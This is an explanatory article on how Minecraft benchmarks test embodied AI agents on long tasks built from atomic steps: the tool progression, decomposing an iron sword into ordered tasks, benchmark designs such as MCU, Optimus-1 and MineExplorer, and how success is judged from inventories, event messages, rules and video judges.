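# Testing embodied game agents on long tasks built from atomic steps, and how one failed step affects the rest

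## Minecraft as a test of long tasks

An embodied agent perceives a simulated or physical world from within it and acts on that world step by step. Examples include a household robot and a program that plays a video game from the player's viewpoint. Researchers often use Minecraft to test whether such an agent can finish a long task, because most goals in the game depend on smaller ones. To make an iron sword, a player needs wood, then stone, then iron, and has to build several tools along the way. In a benchmark, researchers set a goal, treat it as a series of short tasks, and count how often an agent completes the whole series.

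### The game and its tool order

Minecraft, which Mojang Studios released in 2011, takes place in a three-dimensional world of blocks such as dirt, wood, stone and ore. The player breaks blocks, collects the material, and either places it elsewhere or combines it into new items, which is called crafting. The player has no set goal. In survival mode, the player starts with empty hands, gets hungry, and can die from falls, drowning or the monsters that appear at night and in dark places. A player who dies normally drops all carried items and returns to a fixed point.

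Minecraft generates each world from a number called the map seed. A new seed gives a new arrangement of forests, caves and ore, so an agent that began its last attempt beside an oak may begin the next on a bare plain, and a memorised route is useless. Reusing a seed reproduces the same world, which lets researchers test agents in the same world repeatedly. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its tests on a fixed seed. The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, dropped agents at a random place in a random world. A fixed seed makes two agents easier to compare, but it doesn't show how either would do in a different world.

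Players make tools in a set order because a pickaxe's material determines which blocks they can obtain with it. Minecraft Wiki gives the recipe for a pickaxe as two sticks and three units of one material. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, and a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the player then has to smelt in a furnace made of stone. Gold ore, diamond ore and redstone ore (redstone powers the game's machinery) all require an iron pickaxe. Barring a lucky find in a village chest, the player must therefore progress from wood to stone to iron before obtaining gold, diamond or redstone.

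For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed proficient human players along this route. The median player had a crafting table (the workbench for most tools) after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. A diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, partly because diamond is scarce. Iron is about 20 times as common, according to *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019).

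### What an agent sees and does

Most agents see a first-person image, roughly what a player sees but often at a much lower resolution. The image was 64 by 64 pixels in the MineRL competitions and is 960 by 540 in LiveCraft. The game advances 20 steps a second, and an agent that uses the native interface, the one human players use, sends keyboard and mouse input at each step.

At the level of individual actions, few tasks are simple. According to Baker and colleagues, collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions even when the agent already faces the tree, and a random agent has a one in 2^60 chance of managing it. Crafting requires opening a menu and dragging items into the right slots with the cursor. Mouse movements that normally turn the player's head move the cursor when a menu is open. Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *HiSTEVE 1.0* that their agent was still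 less reliable in menus than in the open world after learning from human demonstrations.

Many researchers spare their agents this work. In the *MineDojo* simulator (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), "craft" is one action that takes a recipe number, and the agent also receives its inventory, health and coordinates as data. Xie and colleagues compared three interfaces. The first offers only screenshots, keys and mouse. The second replaces these with tools for local actions such as "mine this block". The third adds macro commands that find paths, gather materials in batches and craft an item together with its ingredients, and it also reveals blocks hidden behind other blocks. When the world ran in real time, the local tools alone raised all four systems' scores on survival tasks to between 1.7 and 2.7 times their screen-only level. "Craft a stone pickaxe" is a different test under each interface,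 so it makes little sense to rank scores from different interfaces against each other.

Timing also matters, because in LiveCraft's main setting the world keeps running while the model computes its next decision, and a zombie can attack in the meantime. In this setting, one decision can hold down keys for up to 400 game steps, or 20 seconds. An agent that chooses an action at every step would make 400 decisions in that time.

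### Planner, controller and harness

Knowing that a pickaxe needs sticks is a very different skill from steering a cursor 20 times a second, and many Minecraft agents use a separate model for each. The planner, usually a language model that also accepts images, names the next sub-goal. The controller, also called the policy, turns that sub-goal into game actions. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. When asked for a wooden pickaxe, its planner lists five sub-goals (chop a tree for logs, craft planks, craft a crafting table, craft sticks, craft the pickaxe), and the controller works through them in order.

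Planners differ in how far ahead they commit to sub-goals. The planner in *Optimus-1* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) writes the whole list at the start, using a stored graph of which items require which others. Tang and colleagues' planner picks one sub-goal at a time, and only from a set that the controller can carry out. They designed it this way because a local failure may change what is feasible next.

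The harness is the software that connects the two models. It tracks progress, hands over control, checks results and starts retries. In HiSTEVE, a small detector monitors the controller and estimates whether the sub-goal is complete. When the estimate passes a threshold, or the controller uses up the steps allowed for the sub-goal, control returns to the harness, which checks recent images and then moves on, tries again or requests a new plan. With the same controller, the full harness reached goals at more than twice the rate of a version that handed over control after a fixed time, so such an agent's score reflects the whole system, including the harness.

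The alternative is a single model that does everything. Baker and colleagues trained one network on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video to predict a player's next action from the preceding images. It had no planner or list of sub-goals and could not take instructions. To get it to make a diamond pickaxe, they trained it further with a reward for each item along the route, so the rewards supplied the order of the steps. LiveCraft tests newer, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which read the goal, look at the screen and choose the key presses themselves, though they run inside Claude Code or Codex, programs for software work that also act as a harness.

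When an agent with a planner fails, an evaluator can read its written list of steps to see whether the plan was wrong or the controller failed to carry out a sound step. A network like Baker and colleagues' outputs only actions, so the evaluator has to use the game's records to reconstruct how far it got.

### Tasks, episodes and success rates

An atomic task is a short task with a single goal, such as "mine stone", that a benchmark treats as its smallest unit. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *MCU*, modelling it on the unit test in software development, which checks one small piece of a program in isolation. Only the goal defines the task, so "mine stone" is the same task in the rain or with a different pickaxe. The set-up normally provides what the agent needs to pursue the goal, so an agent told to "mine diamonds" may start with an iron pickaxe in hand and diamond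 ore nearby.

Without that help, "obtain a diamond" becomes a long-horizon task, a goal that needs many atomic tasks in sequence. The number of steps varies by source. The MineRL competitions rewarded twelve items from the first log to the diamond, while Zheng and colleagues count more than 20 sub-goals for the same achievement.

An episode is one complete attempt. In MineRL it began with an empty inventory and ended when the agent found a diamond, died or ran out of steps. The budget is the limit on steps or time, and an agent that exceeds it fails, even if it would have succeeded a minute later. MineRL's budget was 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of play. Budgets vary widely. *StructAgent* (2026) allows 12,000 to 18,000 steps, whereas LiveCraft gives an agent ten hours to start from nothing and defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss.

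The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the final goal within the budget. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best entry found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, a success rate of 21%. Fan and colleagues recommend 100 episodes per task. Long runs make that expensive, and LiveCraft has one run for each combination of system, task and setting. One run can show that a system finished a task once, but it cannot give a usable success rate.

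### From one diamond to thousands of tasks

Early Minecraft testing focused on obtaining that single diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the competition drew over 1,000 registrations and 662 submissions, but no team's agent found a diamond. The organisers mainly wanted methods that learn from little experience, so each entry had to learn from scratch within eight million frames, roughly 110 hours of play. The first diamonds came in 2021, on a new track without such limits. The winning team on that track gave its agent 20 hand-designed actions and trained it on 2.5 billion frames.

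A single famous goal works well for a contest, but it is a narrow test. MineDojo broadened the test to more than 3,000 tasks, only one of which was "obtain 1 diamond". About half were programmatic, meaning code could check success from the game state. The rest were creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, with no clear criterion for success.

Zheng and colleagues later found duplicates in that list, including two entries for building the same kind of portal, and tasks too hard for most people, such as building a transport system for a city. They also complained that each new agent came with its own set of tests. In response, they built MCU, which has 3,452 atomic tasks and rules for combining them into larger ones.

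Small tests make it easier to trace a failure to a specific weakness. When Zheng and colleagues moved the task "sleep in bed" from an open plain into a furnished house, one agent, GROOT, sometimes used a chest instead of the bed or walked out of the door. A failed hunt for diamonds would be unlikely to have exposed that weakness. Researchers can also combine small tasks into long tests and know which tasks each test contains. *MineExplorer* (2026) uses a language model to select a set number of atomic tasks, design a scene around them and draw up a dependency graph, which shows the tasks that must be completed before others. The agent sees only the final goal.

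The tool order still serves as a scale of task length in these collections. *StructAgent* lists no more than five sub-tasks for wooden items, about eleven for iron items, and about thirteen for gold and redstone items. However, reported difficulty does not always match length. *MineEvolve* (2026), which takes 70 tasks from MCU, groups gold with wood and stone in its "easy" average. In the Optimus-1 tests, human players completed 86% of attempts at iron tasks and only 17% at gold ones.

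An agent can pass every atomic task and still do badly on a long task built from them. An atomic task starts from a prepared scene, while a step in the middle of a long task starts from whatever state the previous steps left, perhaps at night, deep in a cave, with too little wood. Long tasks also have many steps, and Tang and colleagues note that even small risks of failure accumulate when an agent calls its controller repeatedly.

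Baker and colleagues' 2022 results show that the final success rate on a long task is hard to interpret on its own. In ten-minute episodes, their agent made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found diamonds almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent did better than people at the two earlier milestones and much worse at the last, which the 2.5% alone would not have revealed.

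## Splitting a goal into ordered atomic tasks

A designer splits a goal such as "craft an iron sword" into atomic tasks by working backwards from the finished item. Each recipe requires ingredients and sometimes a workstation, and each of those has its own recipe or source. The designer stops at materials that a player can gather with bare hands.

### From an iron sword back to a tree

According to Minecraft Wiki, a sword takes one stick and two units of a material, so an iron sword takes two iron ingots. DigMinecraft's *How to make an Iron Sword in Minecraft* shows the ingots above the stick in the middle column of a three-by-three grid. The crafting grid in the player's inventory is only two by two, so the sword also requires a crafting table.

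Minecraft Bedrock Archive's *Iron Ingot* lists smelting iron ore in a furnace as the main way to get ingots. A furnace takes eight cobblestones, which a player gets by mining stone. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which takes three cobblestones and two sticks. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. A crafting table takes four planks. One log makes four planks, two planks make four sticks, and a player can chop logs from a tree by hand.

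The trace gives eleven atomic tasks:

| Atomic task | Direct prerequisites | Minimum for one sword |
|---|---|---|
| Chop logs | None | 3 |
| Craft planks | Logs | 12, of which 11 go into recipes |
| Craft a crafting table | Planks | 1 |
| Craft sticks | Planks | 8, of which 5 go into recipes |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks, crafting table | 1 |
| Mine cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe | 11 |
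| Craft a furnace | Cobblestone, crafting table | 1 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | Cobblestone, sticks, crafting table | 1 |
| Mine iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 2 |
| Smelt iron ingots | Iron ore, furnace | 2 |
| Craft the iron sword | Iron ingots, sticks, crafting table | 1 |

These tasks can be drawn as a dependency graph, with each task in a box and an arrow from it to every task that directly requires it. Logs lead to planks, where the graph splits into the crafting table and the sticks. These branches rejoin at the wooden pickaxe, which leads to cobblestone. The graph then splits again, with one branch going to the furnace and the other through the stone pickaxe to the iron ore. Both branches lead to smelting, which leads to the sword. The sticks and the crafting table also have arrows to the later tasks that use them.

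An agent can do only one thing at a time, so it needs its tasks in order. Topological sorting turns the graph into a list in which every task comes after all its prerequisites. It picks any task with no prerequisites left in the graph, adds it to the list, deletes it and its arrows from the graph, and repeats until no tasks remain. This works for any graph without a loop. In a loop, such as two tasks that each require the other, no task can come first.

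The table shows one of exactly six valid orders if the agent makes each item in a single batch. The crafting table and the sticks can come in either order, and the furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, between the pickaxe and the ore, or after the ore. The order of the other steps is fixed. An evaluator who accepted only one of the six orders would wrongly reject the other five.

The graph also covers only one route. Minecraft Bedrock Archive lists other sources of iron ingots, including zombies, iron golems and chests in villages and temples, which hold three to seven at a time. An agent that opens such a chest can skip six of the eleven tasks, from the wooden pickaxe to the smelting, and still make the sword. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues point out that a player can get wool by killing sheep, crafting it from string or trading with villagers.

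### How much wood a sword takes

To find the minimum amounts, go through the list from the end and add up what the later tasks use. The sword takes one stick and the two pickaxes take two each, which makes five. Sticks come in batches of four, so the agent has to craft two batches. With ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up to a whole number, the wood comes to:

- Planks: 4 for the crafting table + 3 for the wooden pickaxe + 2 × ⌈5/4⌉ for the sticks = 11
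- Logs: ⌈11/4⌉ = 3

The crafting table counts once, although four recipes need it, because crafting does not use it up. Ingredients such as sticks count every time.

The furnace also needs fuel, which no crafting recipe lists. Three logs are still enough, because they leave one plank and three sticks to burn. A plank can smelt one and a half items and a stick half an item, so the leftovers can smelt three items, one more than the two pieces of ore require.

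In the Optimus-2 paper, Li and colleagues give larger amounts for the same sword: 7 logs, 21 planks and 5 sticks, in a plan of 12 sub-goals. The number of sticks is exact, but they do not explain the extra wood. Their other plans suggest that much of it comes from the way they count. Their torch plan has 13 planks and 3 sticks. A torch requires coal, and mining coal requires a wooden pickaxe, so seven of the planks go into the crafting table and the pickaxe. That leaves six planks for three sticks, or two per stick. The recipe makes four sticks from two planks, so the total seems to include a whole batch for every stick.

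The same rule gives 4 + 3 + 2 × 5 = 17 planks for the sword. The remaining four would be enough for a second crafting table. Even that doesn't explain the seventh log, since six logs already make 24 planks. Other plans also seem to include materials for shared equipment more than once. The plan for a golden shovel has 19 cobblestones, which is enough for a stone pickaxe and two furnaces, but the agent crafts only one furnace.

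The surplus could serve as fuel or replace lost items, though Li and colleagues do not describe it as a reserve. Collecting the four extra logs takes up little of the agent's ten minutes for the sword. At 60 attack actions per log, they take at least 240 game steps, or 12 seconds.

### How Optimus-1 looks up prerequisites

Optimus-1 performs the backward trace automatically. Li and colleagues store recipes in a Hierarchical Directed Knowledge Graph, in which each node is an object and each arrow points from a material to something a player can make with it. Given a target item, the program finds its node, extracts the subgraph connected to it, and sorts it topologically. The planner, GPT-4V, then writes sub-goals from the sorted list and the current game image.

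Li and colleagues show the steps for a wooden sword. A script collects four relationships from the Minecraft Wiki:

- one stick, two planks and a crafting table give a wooden sword
- one log gives four planks
- two planks give four sticks
- four planks give a crafting table

After sorting, the list is one sword, one crafting table, one stick, eight planks and two logs. Two of the planks are for the sword, two are for a batch of sticks and four are for the table. A language model then reverses the list to make a plan that starts with the logs and ends with the sword.

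Only some of the graph's entries come from the wiki. Li and colleagues first let the controller experiment with random materials. If it receives three planks and two sticks and succeeds in crafting a wooden pickaxe, the program adds that recipe to the graph. The recipe they print for this example leaves out the crafting table. A topological sort can order only the prerequisites in the graph, so a plan from this entry alone could place the pickaxe before the table. In a second phase, the agent learns from wiki-based plans for five tasks per group, none of which are in the benchmark. A graph of 851 objects uses less than one megabyte.

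Li and colleagues ran the agent with and without this graph on 18 of the benchmark's tasks, keeping the agent's other parts in place. Without the graph, the success rate fell from 94% to 64% on stone items and from 53% to 24% on iron items. GPT-4V therefore did not reliably supply the recipes from its own training.

A plan can need steps that are not in the recipe graph. When Optimus-1 starts a diamond task inside a cave, its planner has to add "leave the cave" before "chop a tree", and only the image shows that this is necessary. A plan can also include steps that help but aren't required. When asked to kill a cow, Optimus-1 crafts a wooden sword first, although a player can do it by hand.

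Access to the recipes does not guarantee a correct plan either. For Optimus-2, Li and colleagues gave the models GPT-4V and GLM-4V a recipe graph and had both write plans. In one plan for a golden shovel, GLM-4V had the agent smelt its cobblestone into plain stone before crafting the stone pickaxe. No recipe requires this step, and a pickaxe cannot be made from plain stone.

### The 67-task benchmark

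Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 67 such goals for Optimus-1 and used it again for Optimus-2. The goals are divided into seven groups, most of them named after materials in the tool progression. The time limits range from three minutes to half an hour at 20 game steps a second.

| Group | Tasks | Example | Average sub-goals | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | Wooden axe | 4.6 | 3,600 |
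| Stone | 9 | Stone pickaxe | 8.8 | 7,200 |
| Iron | 16 | Iron pickaxe | 12.8 | 12,000 |
| Gold | 6 | Gold ingot | 15.8 | 36,000 |
| Diamond | 7 | One mined diamond | 15.1 | 36,000 |
| Redstone | 6 | Piston | 17.5 | 36,000 |
| Armour | 13 | Iron helmet | 15.9 | 36,000 |

The shortest task, the crafting table, has 3 sub-goals, and the longest, the compass, has 23. The agent starts every attempt in survival mode with an empty inventory, at a random place in a random world, so it has to gather every material itself.

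Li and colleagues set a minimum of 30 attempts per task. The Optimus-2 results come from 30 to 67 attempts each, while the Optimus-1 results for three tasks fall slightly short, with 26 or 27.

The step limits are based on the time human players needed. Ten volunteers, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, attempted every task ten times under the same settings. The limit is almost six times the human average for wooden items but only a little over twice the average for iron and diamond items, so a slow agent has much less spare time on the longer chains.

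The benchmark makes the game easier than normal by brightening dark scenes with a night-vision effect and making diamonds more common. To reduce the role of luck, Li and colleagues raised the chance of a diamond at the depths where it occurs from 0.0846% to 20%. A diamond task in this benchmark therefore mostly tests whether an agent can reach the right depth with an iron pickaxe. Searching for the ore, which takes up much of the time in the normal game, matters far less.

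Most of the 67 tasks also depend on the same first nine or ten steps, so their results are not independent. All 48 tasks outside the wood and stone groups require iron, so an agent that is bad at finding iron ore will do badly on all of them.

### Atomic tasks in MCU

Zheng and colleagues built MCU in the opposite direction, collecting small goals first and then writing rules for joining them. They took tasks from earlier benchmarks and the Minecraft Wiki, brainstormed others with experienced players and language models, and generated many from the game's own data. For example, they made a "craft" task for each item the game marks as craftable. They removed duplicates, tasks too hard for human players, and tasks they could divide into two or more atomic ones. They sorted the remaining 3,452 tasks into 11 categories and 41 subcategories.

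Only the goal defines an MCU task, so the starting conditions can vary. Each attempt begins in a state *s₀* drawn from *P*(*s₀* | *g*), a probability distribution over suitable starting states for the goal *g*. The state includes the location, the weather, the agent's inventory and any animals nearby.

"Craft a diamond sword" is one of MCU's atomic tasks, because the agent starts with the materials. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the agent always starts with nothing, so the same goal requires a chain of 15 sub-goals.

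The language model GPT-4o writes the game commands that set up each starting state. In one example, the agent has to trade for an iron helmet, so the commands give it ten emeralds, twice what it needs, and place an armourer beside it. Zheng and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to supply surplus materials because language models make mistakes with exact quantities. The example also includes 64 diamonds unrelated to the trade. Unrelated items make the scene less predictable, and in some harder versions the agent also carries random items copied from human players' inventories.

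A generated task may be impossible, such as mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe, so Zheng and colleagues check the tasks at several points. People and scripts inspect the list of goals. GPT-4o then reviews each set-up it has written and starts again if it finds a mistake, such as a sheep hunt with only cows nearby. Finally, the simulator runs the commands and returns any error messages to GPT-4o, which tries again.

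These checks catch faulty commands and obvious mismatches, but a set-up can pass the simulator and still pose the wrong task. In one of the worked examples that Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4o, the task is to trade for an iron helmet *or* mine stone, but the description written for the agent is to trade for the helmet *and* mine stone. In another, "craft a crafting table and go explore" becomes "craft a crafting table". The commands in both examples could still run without an error.

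To make larger tasks, Zheng and colleagues join atomic ones with "and", "or" and "then", and add constraints on when, where or how the agent must act. The game's recipes determine which combinations can work. In one example, the agent must mine an oak log or grass with bare hands and then craft sticks. Only the log provides wood for the sticks, so an agent that picks the grass completes the first step but cannot complete the second unless its starting inventory includes wood.

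### Three kinds of composition

Benchmarks use "compositional" for tasks with quite different structures. When the steps are real prerequisites, as in crafting an iron sword, the game enforces their order. An agent without a stone pickaxe cannot get iron ore, however well it could carry out the remaining steps.

Other compositions combine unrelated tasks, such as MCU's "Find melon and mine lodestone." Neither part helps with the other, so the agent can do them in either order, and it can still mine the lodestone if it fails to find a melon. Such a task tests whether the agent remembers the whole instruction and can switch between activities, but not whether it understands which steps depend on others.

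Most of MCU's joined tasks probably combine unrelated atomic tasks, because Zheng and colleagues draw the parts at random. Their 3,452 atomic tasks allow almost six million pairs, and few of those pairs are likely to contain a task that depends on the other.

In a third kind of composition, the instruction names one task and leaves its prerequisites unstated. One MCU format uses instructions such as "craft a stone pickaxe from scratch". The agent starts with no tools and has to work out that it needs wood, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and cobblestone. All 67 of Li and colleagues' tasks take this form, as do *MineExplorer*'s, which link up to four steps.

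A task requires the same chain of steps in the game whether or not the instruction lists them, but an agent given only the final goal has to obtain the missing steps as well as carry them out. In Optimus-1, much of that information comes from the stored recipe graph, so its success on these tasks is weak evidence of whether GPT-4V could have worked out the prerequisites by itself.

### How finely to cut

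The game doesn't define what counts as a step, so the number of steps in a task depends on how they are counted. Making an iron sword takes eleven steps if each kind of item counts once. Even with the minimum materials, it takes 28 if every block mined, use of a crafting recipe and ingot smelted counts separately: 16 blocks, ten crafting operations and two ingots. Mining cobblestone, for example, goes from one step to eleven.

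Published counts vary in the same way. Li and colleagues list 13 sub-goals for a rail and 23 for a compass, but the plans that GPT-4V and GLM-4V wrote for these items have 11 and 13 steps. They also list ten sub-goals for a stone pickaxe and eight for a stone shovel, although both tools require the same sequence of items. They count 15 sub-goals for a diamond, compared with 20 or more in MCU, so a 15-step task in one benchmark may be at least as long as a 20-step task in another.

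MCU's atomic tasks differ in size too. "Sleep in bed" requires the agent to find a bed and click on it. "Build a nether portal" requires it to build an obsidian frame and light the inside. MCU has a separate atomic task for using flint and steel, the tool that lights the portal.

The interface also affects where one step ends and the next begins. Mineflayer, a programming library for controlling Minecraft characters, has a craft command, and a single line of Zheng and colleagues' sample code makes an item. Optimus-1 and Optimus-2 move and mine with simulated mouse and keyboard input, but "craft" and "smelt" are also single actions.

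The agents Zheng and colleagues tested had no such command. To make an iron sword by hand, an agent has to open the crafting table, pick up the ingots, place one in each of two squares, pick up the sticks, place one below, put the spare sticks back and collect the sword. Once the table is open, this takes about seven clicks, and the agent has to move the cursor before each one. If it misplaces an ingot, it doesn't get the sword.

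The choice of interface therefore changes which tasks are difficult. Eight of the sword's eleven tasks are crafting or smelting. Optimus-1 needs one or a few commands for each of these once it has the materials and any workstation required. Its successful sword attempts averaged 5,625 game steps, and most of that time must have gone into the other three tasks (chopping logs, mining stone and mining iron ore) and the searching and walking between them. An agent limited to mouse and keyboard has to control its movements precisely in all eleven tasks.

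## Judging success from the game's feedback

Most tasks in the tool order end with an item in the agent's inventory, so the simplest way to judge success is to count the items there. The simulator keeps an exact record of the inventory, which an evaluator can read even when the agent sees only images. Finding a villager or killing a spider may not add an item to the inventory, so those goals require other records. No record in the game is enough to determine whether the agent achieved a goal such as "decorate the cave".

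### Counting items in the inventory

Tang and colleagues write the inventory test as a formula. Let *N₀*(*g*) be the number of target items *g* that the agent holds at the start, *Nₜ*(*g*) the number it holds at step *t*, and *δ* the required increase. Then:

*C* = 1 if *Nₜ*(*g*) − *N₀*(*g*) ≥ *δ*, and *C* = 0 otherwise.

A value of 1 means success. Tang and colleagues use the formula to reward their controller during training, but an evaluator can apply it to any attempt.

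Suppose an agent starts with one iron ingot and has to get two more, so *δ* is 2:

| What the agent has just done | Ingots in inventory | Increase | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken two blocks of iron ore and left the ore on the ground | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked up the ore | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smelted the ore and left both ingots in the furnace | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken one ingot out | 2 | 1 | 0 |
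| Taken the other ingot out | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without the subtraction, the agent would pass after taking out the first ingot, because it would then hold two.

The agent passes only if the items are in its inventory. It fails if it mines ore but leaves it on the ground, or smelts ingots but leaves them in the furnace. This makes sense for a step in a chain, because the agent can't craft a sword from ingots still in the furnace.

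### Event messages and time limits

The game also reports some events as they happen. To collect training data for Optimus-2, Li and colleagues had STEVE-1, an earlier agent that follows written instructions, attempt short tasks. They used the game's reports to decide which videos to keep. For example, the message "obtained new item, diamond axe" meant that the agent had completed "craft a diamond axe". They also discarded attempts longer than two minutes, even successful ones, which left 25,000 videos.

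A message and an inventory count can give different results. If an agent crafts an axe and then dies, it drops the axe, so a count at the end shows no axe even though the message is still in the log. The message is better evidence that the agent can make an axe, while the count is better evidence that it has one for the next step.

Li and colleagues tested Optimus-2 on four short gathering tasks, keeping the two-minute limit but setting no pass mark. They reported the average amount collected per attempt: 15.0 logs, 8.5 seeds, 26.7 blocks of dirt and 25.7 of stone. Readers can't work out a success rate from these averages. An agent that always collects 15 logs has the same average as one that collects 30 half the time and none the rest, but the second agent would have no wood for an iron sword in half its attempts.

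The effect of a time limit depends on when agents usually finish. *MineExplorer* gives each attempt 1,800 steps of a tenth of a second, or three minutes. The benchmark's best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 73 steps in its successful attempts, or about seven seconds. A longer limit would therefore probably have turned few of its failures into successes.

### Rules for places and objects

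Many goals in *MineExplorer* involve a place, a creature or a block instead of an item. To judge success, a program checks five types of rule against the state of the game after every step. Coordinates are relative to the agent's starting point.

| Rule | The agent passes when | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Item held | Its inventory has at least a set number of an item | Mining or crafting |
| Position and facing | It is within a set distance of a target, normally 16 blocks, and faces within 60 degrees of it | Finding something |
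| Inside a box | Its position is within a box-shaped region | Reaching a place |
| Minimum count | A box contains at least a set number of a block or creature | Placing or building |
| Maximum count | A box contains no more than a set number of a block or creature | Killing |

Unlike Tang and colleagues' formula, the item rule does not subtract what the agent held at the start, so a task that asks for an oak log and supplies one would be complete before the agent moved. The instructions to the language models that write the tasks forbid rules that are already true at the start, and one of those models is assigned to check for them.

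The size of the box can also affect whether an agent passes. To test whether an agent has killed a spider, the evaluator checks that no spiders remain in the box. If the box is small, the spider can walk out alive and the agent passes. The instructions therefore specify a box that extends 15 to 20 blocks from its centre for creatures, compared with three to five for placed blocks. Even with a large box, the check doesn't show that the agent killed the creature. An agent sent to kill a zombie would also pass if the zombie burned to death in daylight.

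The position rule is a loose test of whether the agent has found something. It measures only horizontal distance and compass direction, so it ignores height and any walls in the way. An agent standing on a hill could "find" an object in a cave below. In the instructions' example, the target is 8 blocks away along one axis and 3 along the other, or about 8.5 blocks in a straight line. The agent starts within the normal limit of 16 blocks, so it only has to turn towards the target. The rule accepts 60 degrees on either side, which covers a third of all directions.

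Some goals fit none of the five rules well. The instructions recommend the item rule for tasks such as wearing a helmet, because the evaluator has trouble checking reliably what the agent is wearing. An agent with the helmet in its bag would pass. The instructions also recommend this rule for eating and drinking. It can work for milk, which leaves an empty bucket, but not for bread, which leaves nothing, because the rule checks for a minimum number of items and can't detect that one has disappeared.

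The simulator keeps running totals of kills, crafted items and mined blocks that would settle some of these cases, but none of the five rule types uses them.

### How many generated tasks were valid

Because language models wrote the rules in *MineExplorer*, people checked the results. The researchers compared two ways of generating tasks. In one, a single agent produced the whole task in one response. In the other, five agents divided the work: one selected the atomic tasks, one built the scene, one wrote the rules, one looked for steps that required obscure Minecraft knowledge, and one checked the dependency graph and the rules. The agents could inspect the scene in the game and revise their work.

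The annotators saw the tasks from both methods in random order. For each one, they read the instruction, watched a video of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting it and examined the dependency graph. A task counted as valid only if it met all three conditions:

- the dependency graph was sound
- the scene scored at least four out of five for quality
- the rule for every step correctly reflected what that step was meant to achieve

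| Steps in the task | Valid with five agents | Valid with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% |
| 3 | 69% | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | 27% |
| All | 78% | 44% |

Longer tasks are more likely to be invalid because each step has its own rule, and one bad rule invalidates the whole task. The researchers discarded every task that failed the check, which left 813 of the 1,039 that the five agents had produced. Without the check, about a third of the four-step tasks would have had a serious fault, and low scores on those tasks could have reflected the faults as well as the agents' ability.

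A task could also fail the check because of a poor scene or a wrong graph, so the 78% is not the accuracy of the rules. The check also depended on how one model behaved. If Claude Opus 4.6 walked up to a target and looked straight at it, the annotators would not have seen that the rule also passes an agent on the other side of a wall. Some of the 813 tasks may therefore still have loopholes.

In a second comparison, annotators rated how well Claude Opus 4.6 carried out each task on a five-point scale. The average rating was close to four when the program marked every step complete and below three when it marked none complete. The rules therefore generally match human opinion, but these averages do not show how often the program's result differed from the annotators' rating on individual attempts.

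### Goals that no count can settle

For the task "decorate the cave", Zheng and colleagues give the agent ten torches, ten poppies, five flower pots, five units of red dye and two item frames. An inventory test does not help, because decorating uses items up. An evaluator who counted the torches and pots in the cave would pass an agent that dropped them all in one corner and fail one that carved a pattern into the wall. People can usually tell whether a cave looks decorated, but nobody has a rule that a program could check against the game state.

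MCU's solution is AutoEval, which has a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, score a video of the attempt. The model is GPT-4o, and it works in two stages. It first writes criteria for the task, before seeing any attempt. Zheng and colleagues set six dimensions:

- task progress: whether the agent completed the main steps
- action control: whether it avoided irrelevant actions
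- material usage: whether it chose and used materials correctly
- task efficiency: whether it avoided needless repetition
- error recognition: whether it noticed and corrected its mistakes
- creative attempts: whether it tried anything original

GPT-4o fills in the details for each task. In Zheng and colleagues' example for building a house, task progress covers four walls, a roof and a door. For decorating a tree, task progress covers whether the image shows a tree and whether the agent put something on it, and creativity covers colour, layout and variety.

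In the second stage, GPT-4o receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the video, which is one image every 1.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. It has to cite evidence from the images before scoring each dimension from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent). It is also instructed not to credit the agent for materials that the set-up supplied.

A task-progress score can give half the marks to an attempt that gets halfway, so it is not a success rate. The agent GROOT's score of 0.85 for "sleep in bed" in the easy setting could come from many nearly complete attempts or from a mixture of complete successes and failures.

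### How closely AutoEval agrees with people

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between AutoEval and human judges. They collected 500 videos of agents and people attempting 60 tasks, and recruited 20 expert players as judges. The judges watched two attempts at the same task and decided, for each dimension, whether one was better, the two were tied or both were bad. Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs with a clear winner and checked whether AutoEval gave the winner the higher score.

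The 91.5 is an average of F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 here and combine the share of the judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The average covers all six dimensions, including the ones that have little to do with success. Task progress, the dimension closest to success, had the lowest score, 84. AutoEval was still a large improvement over MineCLIP, an earlier automatic scorer that averaged 34.6 across task types.

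By type of task, GPT-4o scored 100 on both survival and exploration, 85 on building, 73 on mining and only 62 on crafting, which also averages 84. Two smaller models did better on crafting when they replaced GPT-4o in AutoEval, with MiniCPM scoring 80 and JarvisVLA 73. These figures are rough, since 236 pairs spread over five types leave few in each. Still, the game can supply an exact count for mining and crafting tasks, so an evaluator has little reason to rely on a video judge for them.

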